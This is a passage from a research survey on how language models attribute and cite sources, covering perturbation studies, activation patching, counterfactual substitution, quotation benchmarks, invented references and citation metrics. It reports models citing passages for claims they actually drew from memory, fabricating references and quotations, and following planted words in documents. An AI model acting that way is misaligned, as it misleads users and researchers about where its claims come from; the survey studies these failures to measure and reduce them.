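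A moved citation isn't always evidence of post-rationalization. The planted words are in the altered passage, so a model told to answer from the passages could be following that instruction. Khan and Bhuyan acknowledge this but did not check by hand how often it applies. This explanation fits the Ledger case poorly, because the planted fragment breaks off before it names a role.

The same study suggests that answering well and citing well are separate skills. Other researchers had trained three search agents from the same Qwen model by rewarding correct answers. These agents followed the planted words about as often as the original model did, and one did slightly worse.

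If four stray words can lead a model to cite the wrong document, a near-duplicate that shares whole paragraphs with the true source should do so more easily, though neither study tested this. The error would also be harder to notice because, unlike the cartoon summary cited for the claim about Ledger, a near-duplicate often does support the claim.

### Inside one model

Tests like these measure how a model's output changes when its input changes. In *How Do LLMs Cite?*, Van Dort and Heuss (2026) instead examined the internal computation that determines whether Llama 3.1 8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, adds a citation.

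The researchers ran each question twice, with instructions to cite the document only if it was relevant. For a question asking for Uganda's capital, the document in one run was "Kampala is the capital of Uganda". In the other run, it was a distractor, a sentence with the same structure about something else. After writing "Kampala", the model could either open a square bracket to start a citation or end the sentence with a period. They selected questions on which the model clearly favored the bracket with the relevant document and the period with the distractor.

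They then used activation patching. This means copying one piece of the model's internal state from one run into the other and measuring how much the output changes. If *d* is the model's score for the bracket minus its score for the period, the effect of a patch is

(d after the patch − d with the distractor) / (d with the relevant document − d with the distractor)

As a made-up example, suppose *d* is 4 with the relevant document and −2 with the distractor. If copying one component's state into the distractor run raises *d* to 1, the effect is 3/6, so that component restores half of the difference.

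The patches suggest a process in three stages:

- Early in the model, the word "Uganda" in the document affects how the model represents the same word in the question. The question is identical in both runs, but copying the internal state at that word was enough to restore or break the citation. The state there seems to record that the document mentions the same name.
- Many components in the middle layers pass this signal on. Disrupting one particular attention head removed more than 60% of the citing behavior, but a single head typically restored only 10–30% of it. Van Dort and Heuss infer that several conditions have to hold before the model cites.
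- Near the end, other components add up the signals and raise the score of the bracket relative to the period.

The internal state at the answer word, "Kampala", was not among those that most affected which document the model cited. If the model had cited the document because it took the answer from there, that state should have mattered a great deal. Van Dort and Heuss conclude that the model relies heavily on matching names between the question and the document, and that this process may run alongside the one that produces the answer. But they didn't trace how the model produces the answer, so they couldn't check whether the two processes overlap.

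The design also makes the study more likely to find name matching. A distractor about another country contains different names from the relevant document, so matching names was enough to tell the two apart. A fairer test of whether the model checks anything else would use a distractor about Uganda that doesn't mention its capital.

Strengthening or weakening these components confirmed that they affect citing. Multiplying their output by 1.2 restored more than 90% of missing citations on the single-document questions, and weakening a stricter selection of them removed 9 of 13 unwarranted citations. The same multiplier was then tested on 6,808 questions from HotpotQA, a dataset in which each answer depends on several documents. The share of questions on which the model cited every document it needed and no others rose from 0.1% to 2.4%.

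That is a large relative gain, but the model still failed on more than 97% of the questions. Some failures were only formatting errors, such as writing "from Document 1" instead of using a bracket. The researchers identified the components by their effect on whether the model cites at all, so the gain may come from citing more often and not from choosing better between documents.

The finding suggests that models may struggle to choose between near-duplicates, although the study didn't test this. Near-duplicates mention the same people, products and places, so a process that matches names would mark all three Node.js manuals as worth citing. The model could use this process to decide where a citation belongs, but not which manual to cite. A version number in the question would help only if the model matched it as reliably as it matches the name of a country.

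### Changing a fact in every passage

Wallat and colleagues' other condition says that changing the information in a cited document should affect the answer. Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Cited but Unused*, use this idea to find out whether an answer came from the context or from memory. Their method, counterfactual value substitution, has four steps:

1. The model answers a question from five retrieved passages.
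2. A program finds a number, usually a year, that appears in both the answer and the passages.
3. It replaces that number with a false one everywhere in the passages, including their titles.
4. The model answers the same question again.

If the new answer contains the false number, the model took that number from the passages. If it contains the original number, the model must have drawn on memory, since the passages no longer include it. The researchers discard cases where the answer contains neither number or where the number also appears in the question.

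One question asked when the Seljuk Empire began and ended. After the researchers changed the starting date to 1866 in every passage, Qwen2.5-7B still gave the correct date, 1037, and cited passages 1 and 2, though neither contained it. When they changed the release date of the first iPhone to 1967, the same model answered 29 June 1967, which is obviously wrong but matches the passages it cited.

The table shows the results for 800 questions per model, of which 417 to 498 gave a clear outcome.

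| Model | Claims from memory | Claims from memory that carried a citation |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 1.2% | 1 of 6 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 6.5% | 12 of 27 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 8.3% | 36 of 38 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 8.2% | 35 of 35 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 13.3% | 50 of 56 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 15.7% | 66 of 70 |

The four models with more than 1.5 billion parameters attached a citation to 89–100% of claims from memory and 93–98% of claims from the passages. Because these rates are similar, a reader can infer almost nothing from the presence of a citation about whether the model used the passages.

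In about a quarter of its records, the largest Qwen model gave a more helpful answer, reporting the false number but warning that the source looked wrong. Asked when the last season of *Jersey Shore* aired, it gave the planted year, 2029, and warned that the information might be wrong. Abbas and colleagues count these answers as coming from the passages. Without them, the model's rate of claims from memory would be 20.0%.

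### Why entailment checks missed these claims

Abbas and colleagues also tested whether an entailment check could identify claims that a model had made from memory. For each claim, a checking model scored how well the passages supported it. A useful check would give a claim from memory a lower score than a claim from the passages. The main checker did this in 45–55% of comparisons, depending on which model had written the answers, compared with 50% for guessing. Three other checkers did no better overall. Checking only the cited passage didn't help either.

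One paper's explanation is that a model answering from memory picks a passage that agrees with its answer, so a check of whether the passage supports the claim is bound to pass. This explains ordinary use well, since a passage on the Seljuk Empire would give the true date. It doesn't fit the paper's own test, in which the edited passages contradicted the answer. None of the 35 claims that Qwen2.5-7B produced from memory cited a passage containing the number in question. A competent checker should have rejected these claims, but their average support score was higher than that of claims drawn from the passages.

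The result also suggests that these checkers are bad at spotting wrong numbers. They were small models, and a stronger one might do better. The weakness matters for near-duplicates, which may differ only in a date or figure. A checker that accepts 1037 when the passage gives 1866 could also accept a $10 million fine when the law sets $1 million.

### How far to trust the rates

The rate depends heavily on how far the researchers moved the number. The table shows the share of claims from memory at three distances.

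| Change to the year | Qwen2.5 7B | Qwen2.5 14B |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 5 years | 4.6% | 8.5% |
| 18 to 40 years (the default) | 8.2% | 13.3% |
| 120 to 200 years | 16.3% | 17.6% |

A model is more likely to reject an edited number that is obviously wrong. It may have used the original passage and relied on memory only after the edit made the passage implausible. Abbas and colleagues accept this and describe the measure as resistance to contradicting evidence. The smallest edits are the best guide to ordinary use and most resemble the differences between two versions of a document.

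The setup also affected how often a model seemed to answer from memory. In an early version, the program did not change the titles, so a passage could say "2029" under the heading "2016 Summer Olympics". A model that took 2016 from the heading seemed to be using its memory. Correcting this cut the rate for Qwen2.5-7B from 18.7% to 8.2%. Its rate also rose from 5.4% to 12.6% when the prompt included four worked examples instead of none.

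The study covers only claims that contain a number, and only open models of up to 14 billion parameters, which are far smaller than the leading models. The rates come from short factual questions. On two other sets of questions, Qwen2.5-7B had rates of 4.5% and 2.4%, but those sets produced only seven claims from memory in total. Three graduate students labeled 120 of the answers without seeing the program's labels, and their majority label matched the program's 83% of the time. Most of their disagreements were over answers that followed the passage while objecting to it.

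None of the passages were deliberate near-duplicates, so the evidence about source confusion is indirect. But an edited passage resembles an updated version of a document the model saw in training. Suppose a model learned from a draft of SB 53 that the maximum fine is $10 million, and a search returns the signed law. If the model answers "$10 million" and cites the law, it has attributed the draft's figure to a near-duplicate. The risk is probably greatest for well-known texts. Qwen2.5-7B relied on memory for 13.2% of claims when it could produce the number without passages, and for 2.9% when it could not.

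### When two documents agree

Substitution shows whether a model used its context, but not which of two agreeing documents it used. Suppose a model has both Newsom's veto message and the press release on SB 53 in its context. When asked how many of the 50 leading AI companies are in California, it answers "32", the figure in both documents, and cites the press release. The table shows what a model that relies on its context should answer after various changes.

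| Change | If it originally used the veto message | If it originally used the press release |
|---|---|---|
| Replace 32 with 35 in both | 35 | 35 |
| Remove the veto message | 32 | 32 |
| Remove the press release | 32 | 32 |
| Remove both | No answer, or 32 from memory | No answer, or 32 from memory |

The columns are identical, so none of these tests can show whether the citation is faithful. Changing the figure in only one document would produce different answers, but it would also create a conflict the model did not face before. An answer of "35" would then show which document the model follows when the two disagree, but it might have used the other one, or both, when they agreed.

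*One Fact, Many Places* (Yuan, Yao and colleagues, 2026) makes the same argument about facts that appear more than once in a long document, such as a chart and a sentence that repeats its main figure. Hiding either or both can't reveal which one the model read. The researchers selected facts with several copies and hid the place that the original dataset lists as the evidence. Across four models, 41–56% of the correct answers stayed correct after this but became wrong when the researchers hid every copy. Someone who hid only the listed place would wrongly conclude that these answers didn't depend on the document. Training methods that reward a model for citing passages whose removal changes the answer have the same problem.

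### Names beside the passages

When two documents contain the same text, a label beside the passage, such as the name of its author or publisher, can determine which one the model cites.

Abolghasemi (2026), in *Evaluation of bias and robustness in search and conversational systems*, tested whether author labels affect which documents GPT-4, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B cite. Each question came with ten documents, only one of which contained the answer. In one experiment, people had written all the documents, but the labels attributed some of them to a language model. When the relevant document had the "human" label and the others had the "language model" label, 57.4% of Llama 3's citations went to the relevant document. Swapping only the labels lowered the share to 45.7%. For GPT-4, the figures were 69.1% and 65.8%.

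Across the experiments, labels changed citation quality by 3% to 18%, and all three models favored documents labeled "human". The effect persisted when invented personal names replaced that word. The experiments measured citation directly, but the models are old, and the nine other documents didn't contain the answer. A label might have more influence when two documents contain the answer.

*In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (Khan, Amani and colleagues, 2026) studied how models select sources, not how they cite them. It tested twelve models on pairs of news stories with the same content but different outlet names, asking which story met higher journalistic standards. Several models strongly and consistently preferred some outlets over others. The form of the name also mattered. GPT-4.1 Nano chose stories from the Associated Press's fact-checking service 80% of the time when it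 saw the service's name, but 53% when it saw the account name on X. Telling models to ignore the source mostly failed to remove such preferences. *Source Preference in the Wild* (2026) also found that models selected the same item more often when it appeared under a preferred source.

If these preferences carry over to citations, they could determine whether a model credits a newspaper or a site that copied its article. A model that favors well-known publishers would often choose the original, but its choice would depend on the publisher's name rather than on which copy it had read.

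Information about the user can also affect which sources a model cites. Hagar (2026), in *From Benchmarks to Behaviors*, asked six models about the 2026 US midterm elections and kept the search results fixed. Adding a stored note that the user preferred a certain publisher made that publisher 33 to 39 percentage points more likely to appear among the first three sources cited. Many users would welcome this, but it also means that two people who ask the same question and get the same search results can see different citations.

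None of these experiments varied a date, a version number or a document's legal status, which are the labels that would distinguish two Node.js manuals or a draft from a signed law. Unlike a publisher's name, these labels can show whether a document is the right one for the question. A model that responds to names might also respond to a line reading "vetoed, never became law", but this hasn't been tested.

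## Attributing quotes and papers from memory

When a model answers without searching, it has no labeled passages to consult, so it must recall both the words and their source from parametric memory. Training makes models much better at recalling words than at recalling where they came from.

### Why wording is easier to learn than origin

A model learns by predicting the next token in a very large collection of text. After the predictions for a stretch of *n* tokens, the training program computes a loss:

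loss = −(log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log pₙ) / n

Here pᵢ is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. Training adjusts the model's parameters to lower the loss. Every token counts equally, whether it belongs to a quotation or to the name of the person quoted.

The Center for AI Safety's 22-word statement on extinction risk is identical on every page that quotes it in full, so each copy trains the model further on the same sequence. The surrounding text varies. One page names the center, another names a famous signatory, a third mentions only "experts", and a fourth may credit the wrong organization. The page's own address and date may be missing from the training text. A model can therefore learn to predict the statement almost perfectly without learning who published it, and not knowing the publisher adds very little to the training loss.

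When pages name different sources for a quotation, training rewards the model for matching how often each source is named. Suppose that 100 pages name a source before quoting the sentence, and that 60 name the Center for AI Safety, 30 name Geoffrey Hinton and 10 name the Future of Life Institute. The loss on the name is lowest if the model gives the three names probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%. Always picking the most likely name gives the right answer here, but sampling in proportion to the probabilities credits the Future of Life Institute one time in ten. If most pages credit a quotation to the wrong person, the most likely name is also wrong.

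Models learn many sources from their training text, since quotation sites print the author's name after each quotation and research papers are full of names and years. Some training methods also deliberately link facts to document names. But in ordinary text, the next word seldom depends on where a sentence first appeared.

Human memory has a similar weakness. Psychologists call the process of working out where a memory came from source monitoring. *Source Monitoring* (Johnson, Hashtroudi and Lindsay, 1993), an influential account of the process, argues that people usually infer the source from whatever else they remember, such as a voice, a place or a feeling, rather than retrieving a label that names it. Someone who recalls a remark together with the sound of traffic may conclude that it came from the car radio. People can therefore easily mix up two sources that left similar traces.

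Like a person, a model has no label recording where a sentence came from and has to infer who probably wrote it, but it has less evidence. A person may remember a detail of the occasion when they read the sentence, and that detail may identify the source. In training, every copy of a quotation adjusts the same parameters, so the model has no separate memory of each place the quotation appeared. It has to rely mostly on style, subject and the names that often appeared near the quotation.

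### Naming the author of a quotation

In *Attribution Bias in Large Language Models*, Berman, Chang and colleagues (2026) introduced AttriBench, a benchmark that measures how well models name authors from memory. They started from 500,000 quotations and kept those of 5 to 30 words, with at most ten per author. They checked 200 of the final quotations by hand and found two with the wrong author.

The researchers also wanted to compare demographic groups, which was difficult because models recognize famous authors more easily and the authors in the original collection were 82% White and 64% male. They measured fame by the number of Google results for an author's name and matched authors of similar fame across groups. This produced two datasets, one with 7,964 quotations divided equally among Black women, Black men, White women and White men, and one with 7,656 divided equally among Asian, Black,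 Latino and White authors.

The researchers then asked 11 models to name the author of each quotation without search. They turned reasoning off, except in GPT-OSS-120B, which ran at its lowest reasoning setting. GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 named the right author for about 25–27% of the quotations in the first dataset and 21–23% in the second. At least six of the other models stayed below 10% on both. Newer models, or the same models with reasoning on, may do better.

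The models seldom declined to answer. The table shows what three of them did on the first dataset, with shares rounded to whole numbers.

| Model | Right author | Wrong author | No author |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 27% | 60% | 13% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 23% | 67% | 11% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 2% | 73% | 26% |

These results are only indirect evidence of source confusion, because the scores don't show whether the wrong authors resembled the right ones. Berman and colleagues do suggest that a model may reason from the kind of thing a writer would have said, and such guesses would tend to produce similar writers. The benchmark also probably leaves out the hardest cases, because the researchers discarded every quotation that the collection listed under several authors and kept only the longer of any two that overlapped.

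For every model, accuracy rose with the author's fame. Matching authors by fame did not remove the differences between groups. In the first dataset, GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 identified White men about 10 percentage points more often than any other group. Nine of the 11 models were at least twice as accurate on White authors as on Asian or Latino authors.

Berman and colleagues found no evidence that the gap arises because quotations by White men appear beside their authors' names on more web pages. They searched Google for the full text of 3,188 quotations together with each author's name. The median number of results was 33 for quotations by White men and 36 for those by Black women, the group with the lowest accuracy. Google's counts are noisy and an exact search misses shortened or paraphrased versions, so the check isn't conclusive, and the cause of the gap remains unknown.

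### Leaving the author out

The researchers also asked the models less directly, by having them briefly summarize the context in which someone wrote the quotation. In one example, GPT-5.1 could name Alice Walker as an author when asked directly but left her out of its summary. For another quotation, its summary did include the writer, who was about as famous as Walker.

Berman and colleagues use the term "suppression" for cases where a model gives no name for a quotation. They are concerned that the rate differs between groups. GPT-5.1 gave no name for 47% of the quotations by White men and 64% of those by Black women. They don't claim that every omission is a mistake, since the model was never asked for a name.

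The names that GPT-5.1 and Kimi-K2.5 volunteered in summaries were no more reliable than the names they gave when asked, which suggests that they weren't leaving names out because they were unsure. In its summaries, GPT-5.1 named someone for about 42% of the quotations in the first dataset and named the right person for 13%, so about 31% of its names were right. When asked directly, it named someone for 87% and the right person for 26.7%, which is also about 31%. For Kimi-K2.5, about 25% of the names were right in both cases.

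In another version of the test, the researchers added five quotations with their authors' names to the prompt: the one in question and the four whose embeddings were closest to it. When asked directly for the author, the models were now nearly perfect. When asked for the context, GPT-5.1 still failed to give the right author about 4% of the time, and DeepSeek-V3.1 about 17%. When the researchers added "mentioning the author if relevant" to the request, all the models were nearly perfect again. Most of the failures therefore came from the wording of the request, not from difficulty telling the five authors apart.

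The task was too easy to show that models can distinguish similar sources once they have the names. The prompt contained the exact quotation, with a similarity score of 1.0 beside it, so a model only had to find the matching text and copy the name. The other four quotations were similar in meaning but not in wording. Two drafts of SB 53 that share a paragraph would give the model two exact matches, and the shared text would not help it choose between them.

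### References recalled from memory

A reference is harder to recall than an author's name, because the title, authors and year all have to match. *CiteME* (Press, Hochlehnert and colleagues, 2024), an early test, gave models excerpts from machine learning papers with the citation removed and asked which paper had been cited. Without search, Llama 3 70B and Claude 3 Opus found between 4.2% and 18.5% of the papers. GPT-4o found 35.3% when it could search for papers and read them. Human experts, who had up to two minutes per excerpt, found 69.7%.

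The scores without search understate what models of the time could recall. To make the benchmark harder, the researchers first ran GPT-4o five times on each of 254 excerpts and removed the 124, nearly half, for which it could recall the cited paper. The scores are from 2024 models and are now of historical interest.

Like AttriBench, CiteME excludes near-duplicates. Press and colleagues examined samples from four older datasets and judged 36.5% of the excerpts ambiguous, often because several papers could fit the description. They accepted an excerpt for CiteME only if a single paper could be the answer. This makes the grading fair, but it removes cases where a model must choose between two papers on the same subject by the same group.

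Models invent references at very different rates. *GhostCite* (Xu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models, which generated 375,440 references in 40 areas of computer science. The share of invented references ranged from 14% to 95%, depending on the model.

A program checked whether each reference was real by searching for its title in bibliographic databases and then on the web. It counted the single-character changes needed to turn the reference's title into each title it found, and converted the count into a similarity score with a maximum of 1. A reference passed if its best match scored above 0.9, which allows for a difference of one or two words in a long title. Xu and colleagues then checked this threshold against their results and found that 0.4% of the references taken from real papers scored 0.9 or lower, compared with 50.3% of those the models had generated.

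The researchers judged each reference by its title alone because they wanted to find nonexistent papers rather than errors in references to real ones. Mixed references, which combine details of real papers, are the most relevant to source confusion, and some of them pass the title test while others fail.

| What the model wrote | Result of the title test |
|---|---|
| A real title with the wrong authors or year | Passes |
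| A complete, accurate reference to the wrong paper | Passes |
| A long real title with one word changed | Usually passes |
| A title spliced together from two real ones | Usually fails |
| A wholly invented title | Fails |

The range of 14% to 95% therefore includes some mixed references and leaves out others, so it doesn't measure source confusion. Xu and colleagues explain invented references as combinations of real authors' names, plausible titles and well-known venues, so a reference that fails the test may still contain real parts. Their program also collects each match's authors, year and venue. Comparing those details would catch a real title with the wrong authors, but not an accurate reference to the wrong paper. If a research group publishes a survey every year under almost the same title, a model could cite the 2023 edition for a finding from 2024, and the reference would pass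 every comparison.

Few invalid references are published, at least in computer science. Xu and colleagues ran the program on 2.2 million citations in 56,381 papers from 2020 to 2025. It flagged 2,530 citations, and 16 people spent about a month checking them. They confirmed that 739 were invalid. These appeared in 604 papers, or 1.07% of the papers. In 2025, 1.61% of papers had at least one invalid citation, up from an average of 0.89% over the previous five years. That average includes years before ChatGPT existed, so some of the errors must have had other causes.

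### When the famous answer wins

A model can have the right fact in memory and still answer with a better-known one. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) calls this inference misalignment, in which the question supports one answer but associations that were common in training favor another. The paper's benchmark, TrapQA, tests whether models can tell similar scientists apart. Additional questions about the facts involved help distinguish a model that lacks a fact from one that has it but doesn't use it. The paper concludes that missing knowledge alone doesn't explain wrong answers. Because the test involves similar people rather than similar documents, it provides only indirect evidence about source confusion.

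The student's question about the Future of Life Institute in October 2025 contains the same kind of trap. Both the name and the date rule out the extinction statement, but that statement is the more famous text. The effect of a clue on the odds of one answer against another is

odds after the clue = odds before the clue × (fit of the clue to the first answer / fit to the second)

Suppose the extinction statement starts out 50 times as likely as the superintelligence statement because the model saw it more often. If the model treats the date "October 2025" as a hint that fits the superintelligence statement ten times better, the extinction statement is still ahead by 5 to 1. A careful reader would treat the date as a requirement and rule out the extinction statement, which is from May 2023, however well known it is.

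Favoring the common answer is a reasonable way to guess when a question contains no such condition. It is right most of the time, which may be part of why the habit is hard to train away.

### A book with 26 bad quotations

In May 2026, Steven Rosenbaum published *The Future of Truth*, a book about how AI affects truth. He had used ChatGPT and Claude for research, writing and editing. Within a week, a reporter had found several quotations that the people quoted did not recognize. According to The New York Times' *Book on Truth in the Age of AI Contains Quotes Made Up*, the technology journalist Kara Swisher never said the words the book attributed to her, and two quotations credited to a book by the psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett don't appear in it. Another quotation began with words that Lee McIntyre, a research fellow at Boston University, had actually used, but continued with a phrase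 he did not remember using.

One of the errors is close to source confusion. Rosenbaum's book credited a quotation to *Artificial Unintelligence* by Meredith Broussard, a professor at New York University, but she said the words in a 2023 interview on the radio show *Marketplace Tech*. A book and an interview with its author share a speaker and a subject, but not their wording. Broussard told the newspaper that the quotation was either an AI hallucination or misattributed, which shows that even the person quoted can struggle to tell the two apart.

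*I wrote The Future of Truth and then found to my alarm* (Rosenbaum, 2026) reports that 26 quotations failed checking. The notes to a podcast interview, *Steven Rosenbaum* (Harbinger, 2026), mention about 20 fabricated ones. We can't infer from the difference that the other six were real quotations credited to the wrong source, because the second figure is rounded and the two counts may not cover the same errors. Broussard's is the only confirmed case of a real quotation credited to the wrong work.

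The case is also weak evidence about memory, because a model could have recalled Broussard's words from training and supplied the title of the better-known work, or it could have found them in a search and mislabeled them. Rosenbaum believes some of the other errors arose during editing, when the AI "fixed" quotations already in the text.

About 30 people worked on the book, which went through five rounds of editing. Rosenbaum recalls that the early AI errors were easy to spot because they came with dead links or false document identifiers, but that some errors that read smoothly survived. Harbinger's notes recommend opening every link and confirming that the exact words appear on the page. An editor who checked *Artificial Unintelligence* would not have found the quotation there and might have deleted it as invented, although Broussard had said it on the radio.

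### Who should answer for an attribution

In *Attributing and situating knowledge cannot be left to language models*, Radu and Rocher (2026) object to using models for attribution at all. A citation gives credit, places a claim within earlier research, and lets others examine it. An author who cites a famous figure instead of the original source therefore credits the wrong person and shows a poor grasp of the field. Radu and Rocher argue that such errors harm researchers from underrepresented groups most, because their work already gets fewer citations. A model can't be held accountable for the harm, so the researcher who uses its text must remain responsible for every claim.

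AttriBench supports the worry about who loses credit, at least for quotations. Berman and colleagues also cite a 2025 study by Jiangen He, in which models choosing references from a list preferred those whose authors had men's names. Neither result shows that models are worse than the people they would replace, and someone defending their use could argue that people are careless too. In the survey by Xu and colleagues, 41.5% of authors admitted to pasting in references without checking them, and 76.7% of reviewers did not inspect references thoroughly.

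People also confuse sources when they do read them. New York University Press withdrew a history of the intelligent design movement in August 2026 because it misquoted Michael Behe, one of the movement's proponents. Retraction Watch reported in *University press removes book about intelligent design for misquoting ID proponent* (2026) that the author, C. W. Howell, had misread a passage in a court ruling as a direct quotation from Behe. Young (2026), in *Publisher recalls book that misquotes Michael Behe*, thought the error was minor and would have published a correction instead.

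If the realistic alternative is a person who copies references unread, a model that searches and shows the passage could well be an improvement. That is a good reason not to ban models from this work, but it doesn't resolve Radu and Rocher's point about responsibility. Howell could explain how the mistake had happened, and the publisher could decide what to do about it, whereas a researcher who passes on a model's attribution unchecked can't explain where it came from.

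Their argument is strongest for attributions from memory. GPT-5.1 named the wrong author for more than half of the quotations in AttriBench, so a researcher could at best use its recall as a hint about where to look. When the passage and its author were in the context, a model asked directly made almost no errors. The researcher would then mainly have to check that the passage came from the right document, which AttriBench did not test.

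## How to measure attribution when sources overlap

Most automatic measures test whether a cited document supports a claim, not whether the claim came from that document. The difference rarely matters when each fact appears in only one document. When documents overlap, a measure can accept a citation that points to the wrong document or reject one that points to an equally good copy.

### Measuring support

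Many later measures build on a definition in *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2021). A sentence *s* is attributable to identified sources (AIS) if the system supplies passages *P* with it and an ordinary listener would agree that "According to P, s". The listener judges what the sentence means in context. In the paper's example, a chatbot discussing George Harrison's first solo album says "he was 25 years old", meaning that Harrison was 25 when the album came out. A Wikipedia paragraph with his date of birth and the album's release date supports this, although it never mentions his age.

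The definition doesn't cover other passages the system could have supplied. If two documents contain the claim, a citation to either one passes, regardless of which the model used. Rashkin and colleagues leave source quality to other measures, so a vetoed bill can support a sentence as well as a law can.

Human judgments are slow, so Gao, Dai and colleagues (2022), in *RARR*, had an entailment model stand in for the listener. For a text *y* and a set of evidence snippets *A*, their score is

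score(y, A) = average over sentences s in y of [ maximum over snippets e in A of NLI(e, s) ]

where NLI(e, s) is the model's probability that snippet *e* entails sentence *s*. Only the best-matching snippet counts for each sentence, so replacing it with an identical passage from another document leaves the score unchanged.

The best-known measures of citations come from ALCE, a benchmark that Gao, Yen and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations*. A model answers questions from 100-word passages and cites them. Let C be the set of passages cited for a sentence *s*, and let φ(x, s) be 1 if text *x* entails *s* and 0 if it doesn't. Then:

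- Citation recall for the sentence is 1 if C is not empty and φ(all of C joined together, s) = 1. Otherwise it is 0.
- A citation *c* is irrelevant if φ(c, s) = 0 and φ(C without c, s) = 1. In other words, the passage doesn't support the sentence by itself, and the others support it without help.
- Citation precision for *c* is 1 if the sentence has a recall of 1 and *c* is not irrelevant. Otherwise it is 0.

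The benchmark averages recall over sentences and precision over citations. The names are a little misleading because, unlike precision and recall for search results, neither score compares the citations with a list of correct ones.

The automatic verdicts agreed with human ones 85.1% of the time for recall and 77.6% for precision. The paper's scores for 2023 models are outdated, but its result for copying is still relevant. A system that copied the top search result and cited it scored 99.4% on both recall and precision. ALCE scores fluency and correctness separately to detect this kind of copying. But a system that copied a paragraph from last year's version of a law would also get near-perfect citation scores.

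*On-Device Deep Research at 4B* (2026) still takes its claim-level precision and recall from ALCE, as does CheckThat!, a yearly contest in automated fact-checking. In one of the contest's 2026 tasks, systems wrote a fact-checking article about each of 1,158 claims, using web pages supplied with the claim. The organizers' description, *The CLEF-2026 CheckThat! Lab* (2026), defines a citation as correct if its evidence entails the text attributed to it.

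*Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track* (Upadhyay, Thakur and colleagues, 2026) describes another large evaluation, in which assessors judged support by comparing each sentence of an answer with the document it cited. The organizers had removed duplicates from the document collection beforehand. This makes search results cleaner, but it gives systems fewer chances to cite the wrong copy than they would have on the open web.

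### How the wrong document passes

Two California AI bills show when an entailment check catches a wrong source. Suppose a model takes three statements from SB 1047, the vetoed bill, and cites SB 53 for all of them.

| Statement in the answer | Does SB 53 contain it? | Entailment check |
|---|---|---|
| Developers must be able to carry out a full shutdown | No | Fails |
| The bill provides for CalCompute, a public computing cluster | Yes | Passes |
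| SB 1047 provides for CalCompute | It has the cluster, but it isn't SB 1047 | Depends on whether the passage shows which bill it is from |

The statement about CalCompute has perfect recall and precision scores. Neither formula refers to SB 1047, so the scores can't reflect that the model should have cited it.

An entailment check receives only a passage and a sentence, so naming the bill in the sentence doesn't help if the passage has no label identifying its source. If chunking leaves the same words about CalCompute from both bills, the check has the same input for both citations and should return the same verdict. It will then either accept the wrong citation or reject the right one. A better judge would have the same problem, because the passage doesn't show which bill it came from. The same is true of "the 2023 statement said" when the chunk contains only the phrase that the 2023 and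 2025 statements on AI share.

Adding the document's title and date to the passage would solve this. ALCE's checker receives the title and the text, but no separate date. That input is enough to tell SB 1047 from SB 53 if the titles contain the bill numbers, but not to tell apart two versions of the Localism Act 2011 from different dates.

Galat and Rizoiu (2026), in *UTS at CheckThat! 2026*, found that adding information about the source can lower a citation score. Their system put a sentence from each web page into a template with a citation. When they added the name of the reviewer who had fact-checked the claim, citation precision and recall fell by 0.037 on a scale from 0 to 1. They report that the judge also rejected verdicts and dates inserted into cited sentences, because the cited pages didn't contain them. The judge was following its instructions, but such a rule discourages precise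 attribution. "California has 32 of the 50 leading AI companies" will pass more easily than "Newsom wrote in September 2024 that California has 32 of them", even though the longer sentence tells the reader much more about the source.

Adding "According to" and the website's domain had the opposite effect, raising precision and recall by 0.035. A page's text may not include its domain, so the judge may have accepted names it couldn't verify. The judge was Llama 3.2 1B, a very small model that Galat and Rizoiu describe as generous and driven by surface patterns. A larger judge might treat names and dates more consistently.

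Finer categories than pass or fail help when near-duplicates disagree. Yue, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Automatic Evaluation of Attribution by Large Language Models*, sort citations into attributable, extrapolatory (the source lacks the information) and contradictory. If an answer gives the $10 million fine from a draft of SB 53 but cites the signed law, the citation is contradictory, which is more informative than a plain failure. However, the scheme has no category for a document that supports the claim but is the wrong source, so citing the wrong bill for CalCompute would count as attributable.

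Measures that compare citations with an answer key can catch that error. The survey *Large Language Model Sourcing* (2025) describes a measure that calculates the overlap between a response's citations and a list of correct ones. *Explicit Evidence Grounding via Structured Inline Citation Generation* (2026) scores whether a citation is the right one separately from whether it supports the claim, a distinction that any test of source confusion needs.

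The comparison has to be strict, however. *ProvenAI* (2026) matches cited titles with correct ones by their Jaccard overlap, the share of their words that appear in both. Its looser setting accepts any overlap of 0.34 or more. "Senate Bill No. 1047" and "Senate Bill No. 53" share three words out of five, or 0.6, so a citation to No. 1047, which was vetoed, would count as a citation to No. 53, which became law. The stricter setting requires identical titles, which would distinguish these bills but not two versions of an act with the same title.

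### How a good copy fails

An answer key can also be too strict. If a fact appears in two sources and the key lists only one, a model that cites the other gets no credit for a correct citation.

Yuan and colleagues measured how often this happens in tests on long PDF documents. They split each question into fact units, the separate facts needed to answer it. A question about the ratio of two figures has two fact units. They then looked for copies, places outside the answer key that establish the same fact by themselves. A strict copy gives the same value for the same thing, as "fully 92%" does for "92%". A loose copy is less exact, such as "about a third" for 33%. The equivalent evidence set of a fact unit *u* is

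E(u) = {passages in the answer key that establish u} ∪ {strict copies of u}

A fair measure counts any member of E(u) as correct. RedQA, the search benchmark built with the RARE method, likewise counts any chunk that states the required fact.

In MMLongBench-Doc, a benchmark of questions about long documents, 19.5% of the test questions examined had a strict copy of a required fact outside the answer key. The share was about half for financial reports, which repeat the same figure in several statements and a summary. The overall rate is probably too low, because the language model that labeled the questions missed some copies. Two people rechecked a sample of its labels. They confirmed all 15 questions labeled as having copies, but found copies in 2 of the 15 labeled copy-free. Correcting for this would give a rate of 30–33%, although 15 questions are too few for a precise correction.

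Copies also changed which systems looked best. MMDocRAG, another benchmark, gives a model 15 candidate passages and images and asks it to cite those that support its answer. It combines precision, the share of citations that are in the key, and recall, the share of the key that the model cited:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

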